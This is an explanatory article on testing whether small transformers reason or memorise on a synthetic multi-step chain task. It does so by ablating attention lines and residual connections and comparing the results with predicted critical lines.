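# Cutting attention lines and residual connections to test whether a small transformer reasons or memorises

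## The task, the network and the two kinds of connection

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers, and outputs a prediction, usually of the next token. A correct answer to a question that takes several steps does not show how the transformer produced it. The network may have combined the facts in the question one after another, memorised the answer during training, or learned a pattern that usually gives the right answer.

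One way to test whether a network reasons or memorises is to remove a single connection inside it, run the same question again and see whether the answer changes. After testing every connection this way, researchers can compare the ones that mattered with the ones a step-by-step solution would need. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to small transformers, dividing their connections into attention lines and residual connections. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

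It is hard even to set up a test of whether a large language model reasons or memorises, because nobody can say exactly what the training data contained or which facts an answer required. Artificial tasks avoid this problem because researchers know their structure exactly and can change it at will. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) also points out this advantage.

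### A task made of pairs

Every input in the task is a list of numbers, which serve only as names. Each pair of neighbours (a, b) is a fact, and it means "a leads to b". After the last fact comes one more number, the start token. The network has to output the token that lies a fixed number of steps further on. Tian and colleagues give this example:

1 2 6 3 2 4 3 5 4 6 4

The first ten numbers make five facts: 1 leads to 2, 6 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 5, and 4 to 6. The start token is 4, which leads to 6, and 6 leads to 3, so the answer to the two-step question is 3. The facts form the reasoning chain 1 → 2 → 4 → 6 → 3 → 5 when put in logical order. The input lists them in a different order, with the fact for the second step, (6, 3), well before the fact for the first, (4, 6).

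A chain must link end to end without returning to an earlier token, so (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1) does not qualify. Shuffling reorders the facts but keeps each pair intact, so the sequence 1 2 2 3 3 4 can become 2 3 3 4 1 2 but not 1 3 3 4 2 3, which contains different facts.

The input does not state how many steps a question takes, so researchers train one network for two-step questions, another for three-step questions, and so on. Each network must answer in a single forward pass, which is one run from input to output with nothing written down in between. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), who designed the task, tested the effect of this restriction on three large models in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus a four-step question of the same kind nine times each and requested only the answer. The models were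 right in 3 of the 27 attempts, but all three could solve it when they wrote out their steps. A single pass leaves no written steps to read, so finding out how a network got from 4 to 3 requires looking at its internal connections.

### Inside one block

The networks that solve this task are decoder-only transformers, like GPT, with a few layers and one attention head per layer. Each layer, or block, consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step. Blocks are numbered from 0.

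Before block 0, the network replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of d numbers, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors for n positions form the rows of a matrix X with d columns.

The attention step multiplies every row by learnt matrices. The matrix W_q produces a query for each position, W_k a key and W_v a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. A causal mask then removes the scores for all later positions, so that information flows only from left to right. Finally the softmax function exponentiates the remaining scores and divides them by their sum, which yields positive weights that add up to one:

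A = softmax( mask(X W_q W_kᵀ Xᵀ) / √d_k )

Here d_k is the length of a key, and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. When that weight is large, researchers say that i "attends to" j.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that where the information comes from and what gets moved are separate matters. The matrices W_q and W_k affect only the weights. What moves depends on W_v and on an output matrix W_o, and since these two always act together, their product can stand as a single matrix, W_vo. The whole attention step is then

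X + A X W_vo

or, for the vector x_i at one position,

x_i + Σ A_ij x_j W_vo, summed over all positions j up to i.

The term x_i is the residual connection, which carries a position's content forward unchanged. Each term A_ij x_j W_vo with j earlier than i is an attention line, which brings in content from an earlier position and transforms it by W_vo. When a position attends to itself, that contribution also passes through W_vo, so it is part of attention and not the residual connection. An input of 25 tokens has 300 pairs of an earlier and a later position, so a network of three blocks has 900 attention lines and 75 residual connections.

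The feed-forward step follows attention. It is a small network that transforms each position's vector separately, using the same parameters at every position, and adds the result to that vector. Tian and colleagues' network then normalises each vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, up to a small constant and a learnt scale. After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is the answer.

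Neither the feed-forward step nor the normalisation can bring in information from elsewhere in the input. Attention lines are worth cutting because information about the facts can reach the last position only along them, either directly or through other positions.

Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the blocks have added since, and each addition stays unless a later block cancels it. Barez and colleagues write the same sum out in full but leave normalisation out of the notation, since for a fixed input it does little more than change the scale. The omission matters more in a cutting experiment, because removing one term changes the size of the vector, and normalisation then rescales all the remaining terms. Wang and colleagues' network normalises only the copy of the stream that each step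 reads, while Tian and colleagues' design normalises the stream itself at the end of every block.

### How one position holds two tokens

Each input position holds one token, but a fact consists of two. In 2024, Wang and colleagues worked out how a trained network can get around this, and the later work starts from their account. In a chain a → b → c, the facts (a, b) and (b, c) appear somewhere in the input, and a is the start token. In the numerical example, a is 4, b is 6 and c is 3.

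Block 0 joins the two halves of each fact. The position of b attends to the position just before it, guided by the position vectors, and a arrives along that attention line. Writing a and b for the tokens' vectors and W_vo(0) for the matrix of block 0, the position now holds

a W_vo(0) + b

If the network only added the two vectors, it would hold a + b, and the sum wouldn't show which token leads to which. The matrix keeps the two vectors separate, and Wang and colleagues call each such matrix a buffer because it acts as a separate storage place within the same vector. Content carried by the residual connection has its own buffer, with no matrix applied.

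They proved that separate storage works if the matrices behave like independent random ones. A later block can then compare a token in one buffer with a token in another. The other stored content changes the score only by an amount on the order of n/√d, where n is the number of tokens in each vector and d is the vector's length. With two tokens and vectors of 400 numbers, that is about 0.1, while a token's vector compared with itself scores about 1. Their trained network had less room than the proof assumes, because its attention lines passed everything through only 64 dimensions.

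Block 1 takes the first step along the chain. The last position holds the start token a, and its query encodes a. The keys of the earlier positions encode whatever sits in the W_vo(0) buffer, which is the first token of each fact. With W_qk(1) short for the product W_q W_kᵀ in block 1, the score between the last position and the position of the fact (a, b) is

a W_qk(1) W_vo(0)ᵀ aᵀ ≈ a aᵀ ≈ 1

as long as training has brought W_qk(1) W_vo(0)ᵀ close to the identity matrix, the matrix that leaves every vector as it is. For a fact that begins with any other token, the score is close to 0. The last position therefore attends to the fact (a, b), and b arrives there as b W_vo(1). Wang and colleagues named this same-token matching. The buffers also settle the direction. In the numerical example the token 4 occurs in two facts, (2, 4) and (4, 6), but only in (4, 6) does it sit in the buffer that the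 keys read, so the step leads forward to 6 and not back to 2.

Block 2 does the same with b. The query now reads the W_vo(1) buffer and matches the position that holds b W_vo(0) + c. c then arrives at the last position, where the output matrix decodes it. A network of three blocks can thus take two steps. The order of the facts doesn't matter here, because both lookups happen at the last position, where the causal mask blocks nothing. Order starts to matter when the chain is too long for the network to take one step per block.

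The one-step version of this mechanism was already known. Elhage and colleagues had found attention heads in two-layer transformers that match the current token to an earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed it. These heads, which they called induction heads, worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

To test whether training produces the two-step version, Wang and colleagues trained a three-block network on 200,000 two-step sequences, each with six facts and a start token. It answered 100% of the held-out questions correctly. When the middle token of the chain, the b in a → b → c, was a number that had never occurred in training, accuracy was still over 82%. The buffer account explains how this is possible. A matrix close to the identity matches any vector with itself, even the random, untrained vector of an unseen token.

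Wang and colleagues also computed the matching matrices from the trained weights. As expected, the values were high where a token was matched with itself and low elsewhere, and this pattern strengthened during training as accuracy rose. Their main calculation ignores the feed-forward steps, but a fuller version that includes them shows the same pattern in most cases. This is good evidence that the network could find its answers by same-token matching, but weaker evidence that a particular answer depended on a particular line, since the matching scores describe the weights in general.

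### Reasoning, memorisation and shortcuts

This task is simple enough to give the contested terms "reasoning" and "memorising" fairly plain meanings. A network reasons about an input if it works out the answer from the facts in that input, using every link between the start token and the answer. Changing one of those links should change the output to the answer the new chain leads to. A network memorises if it gets the answer from an association between inputs and outputs that it stored in training. It then uses the facts in the input, at most, to identify which stored case to reproduce.

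A shortcut is a rule that often gives the right answer without following the chain. In this task the answer is always the second token of some fact in the input, so a network that picked one of these second tokens at random would do much better than one that guessed among all possible numbers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, uses the word similarly, for correlations and surface rules that imitate reasoning. It also reports that a representation of the intermediate item forms in a model's hidden layers when the model combines two facts, but not when it takes a shortcut. In the number task, the intermediate item is b.

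Some researchers use "shortcut" in a different sense, which can mislead here. They say that a transformer takes a shortcut when it solves a problem in a few layers that seems to need many operations in a row. A network that joined several links of a chain at once, inside one block, would be taking a shortcut in that sense, but it would still reason by the definition above because it would use every link.

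Careful design of the data does not remove every shortcut. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) makes this point about logic problems, where the number of rules in a problem carries information about the answer. A network trained on such problems did worse on data that balanced out this feature, which suggests that it had relied on the number of rules. There are countless other features like this, and they combine with one another, so nobody can list and balance them all.

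### Keeping the test facts out of training

To deal with memorisation, Tian and colleagues adopted a simple method from Wang and colleagues that separates training facts from test facts by the difference between their two numbers. In every training fact (a, b), b − a leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5, while in every test fact it leaves 2 or 3. For example, (20, 21) can occur in training, but (67, 74), with a difference of 7 and a remainder of 2, can occur only in the test. Reversing a fact swaps remainders 2 and 3, and 1 and 4, so the training data does not contain reversed test facts either. The training and test facts use the same individual tokens, all between 20 and 100.

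High accuracy on the test set thus rules out plain memorisation. No training sequence contained the fact that 67 leads to 74, so the network cannot have stored that fact or the answer to any sequence containing it. *Pointer Value Retrieval* (2021) had used a similar method on a different task. High test accuracy there might also have come from memorised combinations of digits, so the paper kept certain combinations out of training and tested only on those.

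The split also contains a small shortcut. Remainders add up along a chain, so two test facts in a row, each with a remainder of 2 or 3, always put the answer at a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 from the start token. In training, two-step answers also have one of these remainders seven times out of nine, if the three permitted remainders are equally common. A network could learn this tendency and use it in the test to rule out some wrong candidates without following any links. That would not bring its score anywhere near 100%, so it cannot explain Wang and colleagues' result. It could raise a mediocre score, but such a score is much harder to interpret anyway, because the network may follow the chain on some inputs and guess on others.

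Even a perfect score does not show how a network gets its answers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that learn to combine facts correctly on unseen cases only after very long training, which is known as grokking. Earlier work had credited this to a specific internal path, in which the middle layers recover the intermediate fact. The study found that a network can reach the same accuracy without necessarily using that path. Tian and colleagues evidently did not think their own split settled the question either. They had already kept the test facts out of training, but they still cut connections to test whether their networks reasoned or merely memorised.

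## Which connections a chain-following network needs

Before cutting any lines, researchers have to work out which ones a network would need if it followed the chain. Otherwise, once they know which lines matter, they can easily interpret almost any set of them as evidence of reasoning. The prediction is simple for a three-block network answering a two-step question, because the last position looks up one fact in block 1 and the next in block 2. But Tian and colleagues also gave three-block networks questions of three and four steps. These networks can only follow chains that long by joining facts to each other at several positions at once, before the facts reach the last position.

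Wang and colleagues had already seen this in a four-block network that answered four-step questions, and they wrote a first set of rules for how information could spread between positions. Tian and colleagues revised the rules and proved how far they allow a network to follow a chain.

### The propagation rules

The rules treat every position as a container that holds a set of tokens. At the start each position holds only its own token. Four rules then govern what happens in each block:

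- In block 0, the first token of each fact passes to the position of the second token.
- In every later block, a position passes on everything it holds to any position that already holds at least one of the same tokens.
- Information moves only from an earlier position to a later one.
- Every position keeps what it has, because the residual connection carries it forward.

Writing V_i for the set at position i before a block (after block 0), and V_i′ for the set afterwards, the rules amount to

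V_i′ = V_i ∪ (all V_j with j < i that share a token with V_i)

All transfers within a block happen at the same time and depend on what the positions held when the block began, so a token can cross only one attention line per block.

Trained networks can divide the work less neatly than this. In Wang and colleagues' four-block network, only an early layer matched tokens. Later layers matched positions, linking two containers when both held content from the same place in the input. Tian and colleagues therefore also considered a fuller process, which allows pairing, token matching and position matching in every block. They proved that, from the part of the chain after the start token, the last position ends up with exactly the same tokens under this process as under the simpler rules. The simpler rules are therefore enough to work out how many steps a network can take.

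### How many steps fit into L blocks

After block 0, the position of each fact's second token holds the whole fact. Two neighbouring facts in the chain share a token, so in block 1 the one later in the input receives the other. Block 2 joins two neighbouring pairs of facts in the same way, and so on. After l blocks, some position holds any given run of 2^(l−1) consecutive facts in the chain, whatever order the input lists them in.

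The last position starts with the start token alone and gains nothing in block 0. It then picks up one fact in block 1, a run of two in block 2, a run of four in block 3. Every fact stands before the last position, so the causal mask never blocks these transfers. Over L blocks the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−2) = 2^(L−1) − 1 steps

A good order allows more. If a position stands later in the input than the facts on both sides of it in the chain, it can receive both in the same block, and its run triples instead of doubling. The last position can use only the forward part of the chain, so its best possible total is

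1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(L−2) = (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps

No order can do better than this, because a run can grow only at its two ends, even without the causal mask. Tian and colleagues showed how to build orders that reach it. Three facts go in the order 1, 3, 2, with the middle one last, and nine facts form three such groups, with the middle group last. For four blocks and a thirteen-step chain, the order is 1, then 2, 4, 3, then 5, 7, 6, 11, 13, 12, 8, 10, 9.

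| Blocks | Steps at one per block | Steps in any order | Steps in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 40 |

A network with three blocks should therefore always be able to solve a three-step question. It should be able to solve a four-step question only in some orders, and a five-step question only by guessing or using some other shortcut.

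The any-order figure agrees with an earlier result on a related task. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task in which the network makes k hops. In each hop, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the final a leads to b, and that b leads to c. They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, so L layers can make up to 2^(L−1) − 1 hops. They also trained networks on the task and found that each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a network could learn.

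The two figures agree because every hop in that task goes back to an earlier position, so the facts always stand in reverse order and no position can collect from both sides. Sanford and colleagues' networks still got some answers right beyond the doubling range. Tian and colleagues suggest that favourable orders might explain this, but that seems doubtful because the task's definition rules such orders out. With an alphabet of four letters, a guess is right about a quarter of the time anyway.

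Doubling also appears in work on graph search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes it in an analysis of path-merging, a procedure found in trained networks. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give computer-checked proofs for transformers that explore a directed graph. The first layer of these transformers copies the preceding token, much like the pairing in block 0, and a network of k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead.

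### Four steps in three blocks

The smallest case in which order matters is a four-step question for a three-block network. Take the input

31 59 59 67 74 42 67 74 31

The example sequence contains the facts (31, 59), (59, 67), (74, 42) and (67, 74), followed by the start token 31. The chain is 31 → 59 → 67 → 74 → 42, so the answer is 42. The positions run from 1 to 9, and each fact occupies two of them. All four are test facts because their differences leave a remainder of 3 or 2 when divided by 5.

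Block 0 pairs the tokens along the attention lines 1 → 2, 3 → 4, 5 → 6 and 7 → 8. Each even position now holds one fact, and position 9 still holds only 31.

In block 1, position 8 holds 67 and 74. It shares 67 with position 4 and 74 with position 6. Both come earlier in the input, so position 8 receives both of their facts at once. It then holds 59, 67, 74 and 42, which is the whole chain except the start. Meanwhile, position 9 shares 31 with position 2 and receives 59 from it.

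In block 2, positions 8 and 9 both hold 59, and position 9 also holds 31. The attention line from position 8 to position 9 can therefore carry 67, 74 and 42 to the last position.

| Position | After block 0 | After block 1 | After block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31, 59 | 31, 59 | 31, 59 |
| 4 | 59, 67 | 31, 59, 67 | 31, 59, 67 |
| 6 | 74, 42 | 74, 42 | 74, 42 |
| 8 | 67, 74 | 59, 67, 74, 42 | 31, 59, 67, 74, 42 |
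| 9 | 31 | 31, 59 | 31, 59, 67, 74, 42 |

The rules also send information along many attention lines not described so far. For example, position 1 holds 31, so it passes 31 to position 9 in block 1, where it adds nothing. In total, 38 attention lines carry information, but most of it is already at the receiving position or never reaches the last position.

### Removing each line in turn

One can find the predicted critical lines by removing each line separately, reapplying the rules and checking whether 42 still reaches position 9. The results below are derived from the simplified rules, not measured on a trained network.

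Nine positions give 36 pairs of an earlier and a later position, so three blocks have 108 attention lines. They also have 27 residual connections, which makes 135 lines. Cutting a residual connection removes the position's own content at the end of that block, but the position can still use that content to find matches during the block.

Eight attention lines turn out to be critical:

| Block | Line | What goes wrong without it |
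|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 → 2 | Position 2 lacks 31, so position 9 cannot find the first fact |
| 0 | 3 → 4 | Position 4 lacks 59, so position 8 never receives it and cannot match position 9 |
| 0 | 5 → 6 | Position 6 lacks 74, so position 8 cannot find the fact that leads to 42 |
| 0 | 7 → 8 | Position 8 lacks 67, so it cannot find the second fact |
| 1 | 4 → 8 | Position 8 lacks 59 and cannot match position 9 in block 2 |
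| 1 | 6 → 8 | Position 8 receives 42 only in block 2, too late to pass it on to position 9 |
| 1 | 2 → 9 | Position 9 lacks 59 and cannot match position 8 in block 2 |
| 2 | 8 → 9 | The answer never reaches the last position |

Five residual connections, all in block 0, are also critical. Those at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 preserve the second token of each fact while attention brings in the first. Cutting the one at position 6, for example, removes 42 from the network, because that token occurs nowhere else in the input. The one at position 9 preserves the start token, and without it the last position has nothing to match.

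No residual connection matters after block 0, because the facts a position receives overlap with what it already holds. If position 8 loses its own content in block 1, it still receives 59 and 67 from position 4, and 74 and 42 from position 6, so nothing is missing. Position 9 can likewise recover 31 and 59 from position 2. In block 2, position 9 needs only what it receives from position 8.

So the prediction is that 13 of the 135 lines are critical. A stricter criterion, which requires position 9 to end up with the whole chain rather than just 42, gives the same 13.

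The eight attention lines are the firmer part of this prediction. The rules allow a transfer at every match, and a trained network may well use only some of these transfers. But using fewer can't make up for a missing line, so any network that follows the rules and gets 42 to the last position must use all eight.

The number of critical residual connections depends on which process is assumed. In the fuller process, equal tokens can already match in block 0. Position 5 then sends its 74 to position 8, and position 1 sends its 31 to position 9, duplicating what the residual connections carry there. Under that process, the eight attention lines remain critical, but only three residual connections do, at positions 2, 4 and 6. Finding no effect from cutting the residual connection at position 8 or 9 would therefore be weak evidence against chain-following.

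### The same facts in an unfavourable order

Now move (67, 74) in front of (74, 42):

31 59 59 67 67 74 74 42 31

The facts and the answer are the same, and the input lists the chain in logical order, which a human reader would probably find easier. But under the rules, three blocks are too few to solve it.

After block 0, position 6 holds 67 and 74, and position 8 holds 74 and 42. In block 1, position 6 receives 59 from position 4, but it cannot receive 42 from position 8, which comes later. Position 8 receives 67 from position 6, but not 59, because position 6 did not yet hold 59 when the block began. After block 1, position 6 holds 59, 67 and 74, and position 8 holds 67, 74 and 42.

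As before, position 9 holds 31 and 59 at this point. In block 2 it matches position 6 through their shared token, 59, and reaches 74, the third step. Position 8 holds the answer, 42, but shares no token with position 9, so 42 isn't copied to position 9. One more block would be enough to copy it.

A three-block network can gather all four steps only if the third fact comes after both the second and the fourth. Tian and colleagues call such inputs canonical. The first fact can appear anywhere, since position 9 collects it directly. A random shuffle produces a canonical input one time in three, and the trained networks were far more accurate on these inputs than on the rest.

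The rules predict no critical lines for the unfavourable order. A network that answers an input in that order correctly must have guessed, used a shortcut or found a route that the rules do not allow.

Larger language models are also sensitive to order, though perhaps for other reasons. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) found that fine-tuned models tend to do better on questions that combine several documents when the documents follow the order of the reasoning chain. That order fails in the example above, so a shortage of blocks probably doesn't explain the larger models' sensitivity. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) relaxes the causal mask so that all positions in the problem statement can attend to one another, to make its models less dependent on the order of the premises. Under the propagation rules, this would remove the difficulty because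 position 6 could read the fact at position 8.

### What the rules leave out

The rules describe which transfers are possible, but which of these a network learns depends on its training. The rules also treat each transfer as all or nothing. In a real network, softmax gives every permitted line some positive weight, so content from positions that do not match is also transferred.

The network has to deal with that leakage. Feed-forward steps could do this, but the rules don't include them. Tian and colleagues built a transformer by hand to prove that one can carry out the rules. Its attention scores matching positions at least 1 and all others 0, and its feed-forward steps then discard the unwanted content and put the remaining tokens in chain order. A trained network might also use its feed-forward steps to change or erase what a position holds.

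The rules also assume unlimited storage space. With 81 possible tokens, inputs of 25 positions and three blocks, the spacing in the hand-built network requires vectors of roughly 119,000 numbers. The trained four-step network had vectors of 1,024. Vector size matters in practice. On three-step questions, which three blocks should always be able to solve, a network scored 11.9% with vectors of 128 numbers and 99.6% with vectors of 512.

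Finally, the rules allow information to come only from earlier positions, whereas the actual causal mask also lets a position attend to itself. Under the rules, cutting the residual connection at position 2 in block 0 removes 59 from that position. In a trained network, the position may keep a copy of 59 by attending to itself, after the copy passes through the matrix W_vo(0). The copy would then be in the same buffer as 31, from which later blocks read the first token of a fact. Whether they could still use 59 as the second token depends on the learned weights.

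## What memorising and shortcut networks would show

On the input 31 59 59 67 74 42 67 74 31, a network that follows the chain should have 13 critical lines, eight of them attention lines. Finding those lines in a trained network is evidence of reasoning only if a network that reached 42 in some other way would have different critical lines. The predictions below come from working out what each alternative would require, not from cutting lines in a trained network.

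### Networks that need only the start token

If the facts never changed from one question to the next, 31 would always lead to 42 in four steps, and the network could store that answer in its weights during training. The last position, position 9, holds the start token, so the feed-forward steps there could produce 42 without using the rest of the input. None of the 108 attention lines would then be critical. Of the 27 residual connections, only the three at position 9, one in each block, could be critical. Even these might not be critical, since position 9 may keep a copy of its contents by attending to itself.

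In the number task, the facts change between inputs, so the same start token has different answers and a network of this kind would score badly. Such a network is more realistic where facts stay fixed, as with questions about people and places.

But with fixed facts, a network could also work in steps, storing the separate facts in its weights instead of the finished answer. The feed-forward step of block 0 would then turn 31 into 59 at position 9, block 1 would turn 59 into 67, and block 2 would turn 67 into 74. A fourth block would turn 74 into 42. All of this would happen at position 9, so again no attention line would be critical, and only the residual connections at that position could be.

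The critical-line graph could therefore look the same whether a network had memorised that 31 gives 42 or had gone through every link. By the definition used so far, the step-by-step network doesn't reason about its input, because the facts come from its weights. It does combine facts, but an almost empty graph wouldn't show that.

### Looking up the whole input

A network could also memorise entire training sequences with their answers. To recognise a sequence, it has to bring the tokens together at the last position. Suppose it had seen the nine-token input in training and needed every token to recognise it. If each token reached position 9 by only one route, at least eight attention lines would be critical, because at least one line must leave each of the eight earlier positions.

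Chain-following also predicts eight critical attention lines here, one leaving each position from 1 to 8. Together they bring every token in the input to position 9, so a lookup network could use the same lines to pair neighbouring tokens, merge the pairs and recognise the result. Even a perfect match with the prediction would therefore not rule out a lookup on this input.

The difficulty arises because the question in the example needs every fact. The four-step networks that Tian and colleagues trained read 25 tokens, made up of a start token and twelve facts, and a four-step question needs only four of those facts. A chain-following network should not depend on the other eight, but a lookup network that needed every token would, and it would have at least 24 critical attention lines. Researchers can therefore learn more from cutting lines that lead out of unneeded facts than from counting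 critical lines.

But a lookup may not need every token. Tian and colleagues' four-step dataset held six million sequences, 90% of them for training. With 81 possible tokens, four positions allow about 43 million combinations, so if the tokens were independent, four would usually be enough to identify one training sequence. A network that relied on just four tokens would have few critical lines, and one that relied on many overlapping clues might have none, because the remaining clues would still identify the sequence after any single cut.

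The test facts never occurred in training, so a network could look up answers only for training inputs, where it may have both a stored answer and a procedure for working it out.

### Guessing from surface cues

In the example, 42 is the only token that stands second in a fact and never first. A network could pick it out on that basis without following any links. It might do so as follows. In block 0, the feed-forward step gives each token a plus sign if it stands second in its fact and a minus sign if it stands first. In block 1, the last position attends equally to all earlier positions and adds up what it receives:

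(59 + 67 + 42 + 74) − (31 + 59 + 74 + 67) = 42 − 31

Each number here stands for a token's vector. Everything cancels except 42, with a plus sign, and the start token, with a minus sign, so the network outputs 42.

Without the attention line 6 → 9 in block 1, 42 never reaches position 9 and the answer is wrong. Cutting 3 → 9, 5 → 9 or 7 → 9 leaves another token with an uncancelled plus sign, which ties with 42, so the answer may change. Cutting any of the other four lines does not change the answer. This network would have one to four critical attention lines, all in the same block and all leading straight to position 9, but in the chain-following graph, six of the eight lines connect earlier positions with each other.

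Researchers could also detect this shortcut without cutting anything. It works just as well when the facts are in the unfavourable order, where a three-block network that follows the chain should fail. It also gives the wrong answer whenever the chain continues past the correct one, as in the report's first example, where the chain ends at 5 but the two-step answer is 3.

Other shortcuts may follow part of the chain. A rule that looked one step ahead and then guessed would make only some of the predicted lines critical. In language models, surface cues are harder to list. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) warns that apparent progress on factual questions may partly reflect names that often occur together in the training text. Arithmetic is less prone to this because the numbers and operations vary, but models can use shallow rules there too.

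| How the network gets 42 | Critical attention lines | Where they run |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the chain in the input | 8 | Mostly between facts |
| Has stored the answer for 31 | 0 | – |
| Steps through facts stored in its weights | 0 | – |
| Looks up the sequence and needs every token, each by one route | 8 or more | At least one from every earlier position |
| Looks up the sequence from overlapping clues | Possibly 0 | – |
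| Picks the token that never stands first | 1 to 4 | Straight to position 9 |

Having many critical lines therefore does not prove that a network reasons, nor does having few prove that it memorises. The positions that the lines connect are better evidence than their number, but even they may not be enough to tell reasoning from memorisation when the input has no unneeded facts.

### One task, two known solutions

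Testing these predictions requires trained networks whose method of solving the task can be identified without cuts. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed an arithmetic task that makes this possible.

Each input contains a number, called the key item, followed by two operation tokens. The other numbers are irrelevant. Operation 1 adds 5, operation 2 adds 1, operation 3 subtracts 2 and operation 4 subtracts 8, so the key item 30 followed by 1 and 2 gives 36. The four operations make 16 ordered pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the correct results for 14 of them. For the pair (3, 4), they deliberately taught the networks to subtract 6 instead of the correct 10. They left the pair (4, 3) out of training.

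The answer for (4, 3) then shows what a network has learned. A network that combines the two operations subtracts 10, so with the key item 99 it answers 89. A network that treats (4, 3) as the mirror image of (3, 4) copies the false rule and subtracts 6, so it answers 93.

The kind that emerged depended on the size of the random weights before training. Zhang and colleagues drew these weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer. For a layer with 100 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ = 1 gives 0.01. Small initial weights led to composition, and larger ones led to the copied, symmetric answer. With still larger initial weights, deep networks did poorly even on pairs they had trained on. A multi-head GPT-2 model showed a similar trend.

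For each setting, the researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers separately. Their results are therefore better evidence of which solution a setting can produce than of how often it does so.

They explain the pattern by how much a network has to learn. Composition requires only the four operations, while the symmetric solution requires ten rules, one for each of the four repeated pairs, such as (2, 2), and one for each of the six mirrored pairs. A network that starts with small weights builds up its capacity gradually, so it tends to reach the solution with less to learn. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that the weights of composing networks pointed in only a few directions.

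Zhang and colleagues also traced how information moved through two-block networks of each kind, given the key item 99 and the pair (4, 3):

- **Symmetric solution:** Block 0 brings both operation tokens to the last position, where they form a joint code for the pair. Block 1 brings in the key item, and the residual connection keeps the code in place.
- **Composition:** Block 0 brings the key item to each of the two operation positions. Block 1 then brings the contents of both positions to the last position, which combines them.

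If each network needs all of these attention lines and no others, the symmetric network has three critical lines and the composing network has four. The positions of the critical lines would distinguish the networks much better than their number, because only the composing network needs the lines from the key item to the operations.

Neither network has a line from the first operation to the second. All four operations add or subtract a fixed amount, so their order makes no difference and the network can process them in parallel. A network can therefore really compose the operations without showing anything that looks like a chain.

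These are still predictions, because Zhang and colleagues identified the routes from attention diagrams rather than by cutting. They drew each attention line with a thickness proportional to its weight and hand-coloured the lines that seemed to contribute most to the output. A large weight shows where a position attended, but the answer may not have depended on it.

Other measurements support the two accounts. In the symmetric network, mirrored pairs produced similar vectors after the first attention step. In the composing network, inputs with the same answer produced nearly parallel vectors at the last position. For example, 36 with (3, 3) and 30 with (2, 2) both give 32. The symmetric network showed no such alignment, which suggests that its last feed-forward step had memorised the outputs separately.

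Later work makes such networks easier to produce. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) found that stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also makes composition more likely. The paper examined the internal mechanism only in small models on synthetic data.

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, replaced the additions and subtractions with eight random rearrangements of 16 symbols, so that the order of the operations usually matters. Ali trained the networks on 45 of the 64 possible pairs and tested them on the other 19. Without weight decay, they got only 13% to 17% of the unseen pairs right, whatever the size of their initial weights. With weight decay, the best setting reached 90%, using moderate initial weights rather than the smallest. In a separate comparison, all 12 runs with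 larger initial weights scored at least 84%, but only 8 of the 12 with small ones scored above 50%.

The timing of weight decay mattered even more. Applying it only during the first 5,000 of 20,000 training steps left accuracy at about 15%, but starting that period 400 steps later raised accuracy to 93%. Researchers can therefore take the same design and data, train two networks in almost the same way, and get one that composes and one that memorises. This needs little compute, since all of Ali's experiments together took about 20 hours on an ordinary processor.

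### Two-step questions about stored facts

In the idealised network that steps through stored facts, all the computation happened at one position. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied how a trained network does something similar. (This is a different group from the one that designed the number task.) The questions have three tokens, such as "Barack, wife, born in". To answer, the network has to get from Barack to Michelle and from Michelle to 1964, and neither fact is in the input.

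The researchers generated 40,000 single facts about 2,000 artificial entities, then trained an eight-block transformer on all the facts and many two-step questions. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered over 99% of the training questions correctly but had never got more than 9.2% of new two-step questions right. After roughly fifty times as much training, it got close to 100% of the new questions right too, which is another case of grokking.

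To trace the mechanism, they replaced the network's internal state at one position with its state from a slightly different question, and counted how often the answer changed. After grokking, the blocks up to block 5 work out the intermediate entity, Michelle, at the position of "wife". The later blocks move it to the last position, "born in", and retrieve the second fact there. So the real network has to pass information between two positions, but no attention line links one fact to another.

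A network that had memorised the answer would also have to combine Barack and both relations at the last position. It might well use some of the same lines, but probably in earlier blocks. Replacing the state at "wife" in block 5 had very little effect on the answer before grokking, but much more as grokking progressed. Cutting the line from "wife" to "born in" in the later blocks should therefore do little damage before grokking and much more afterwards.

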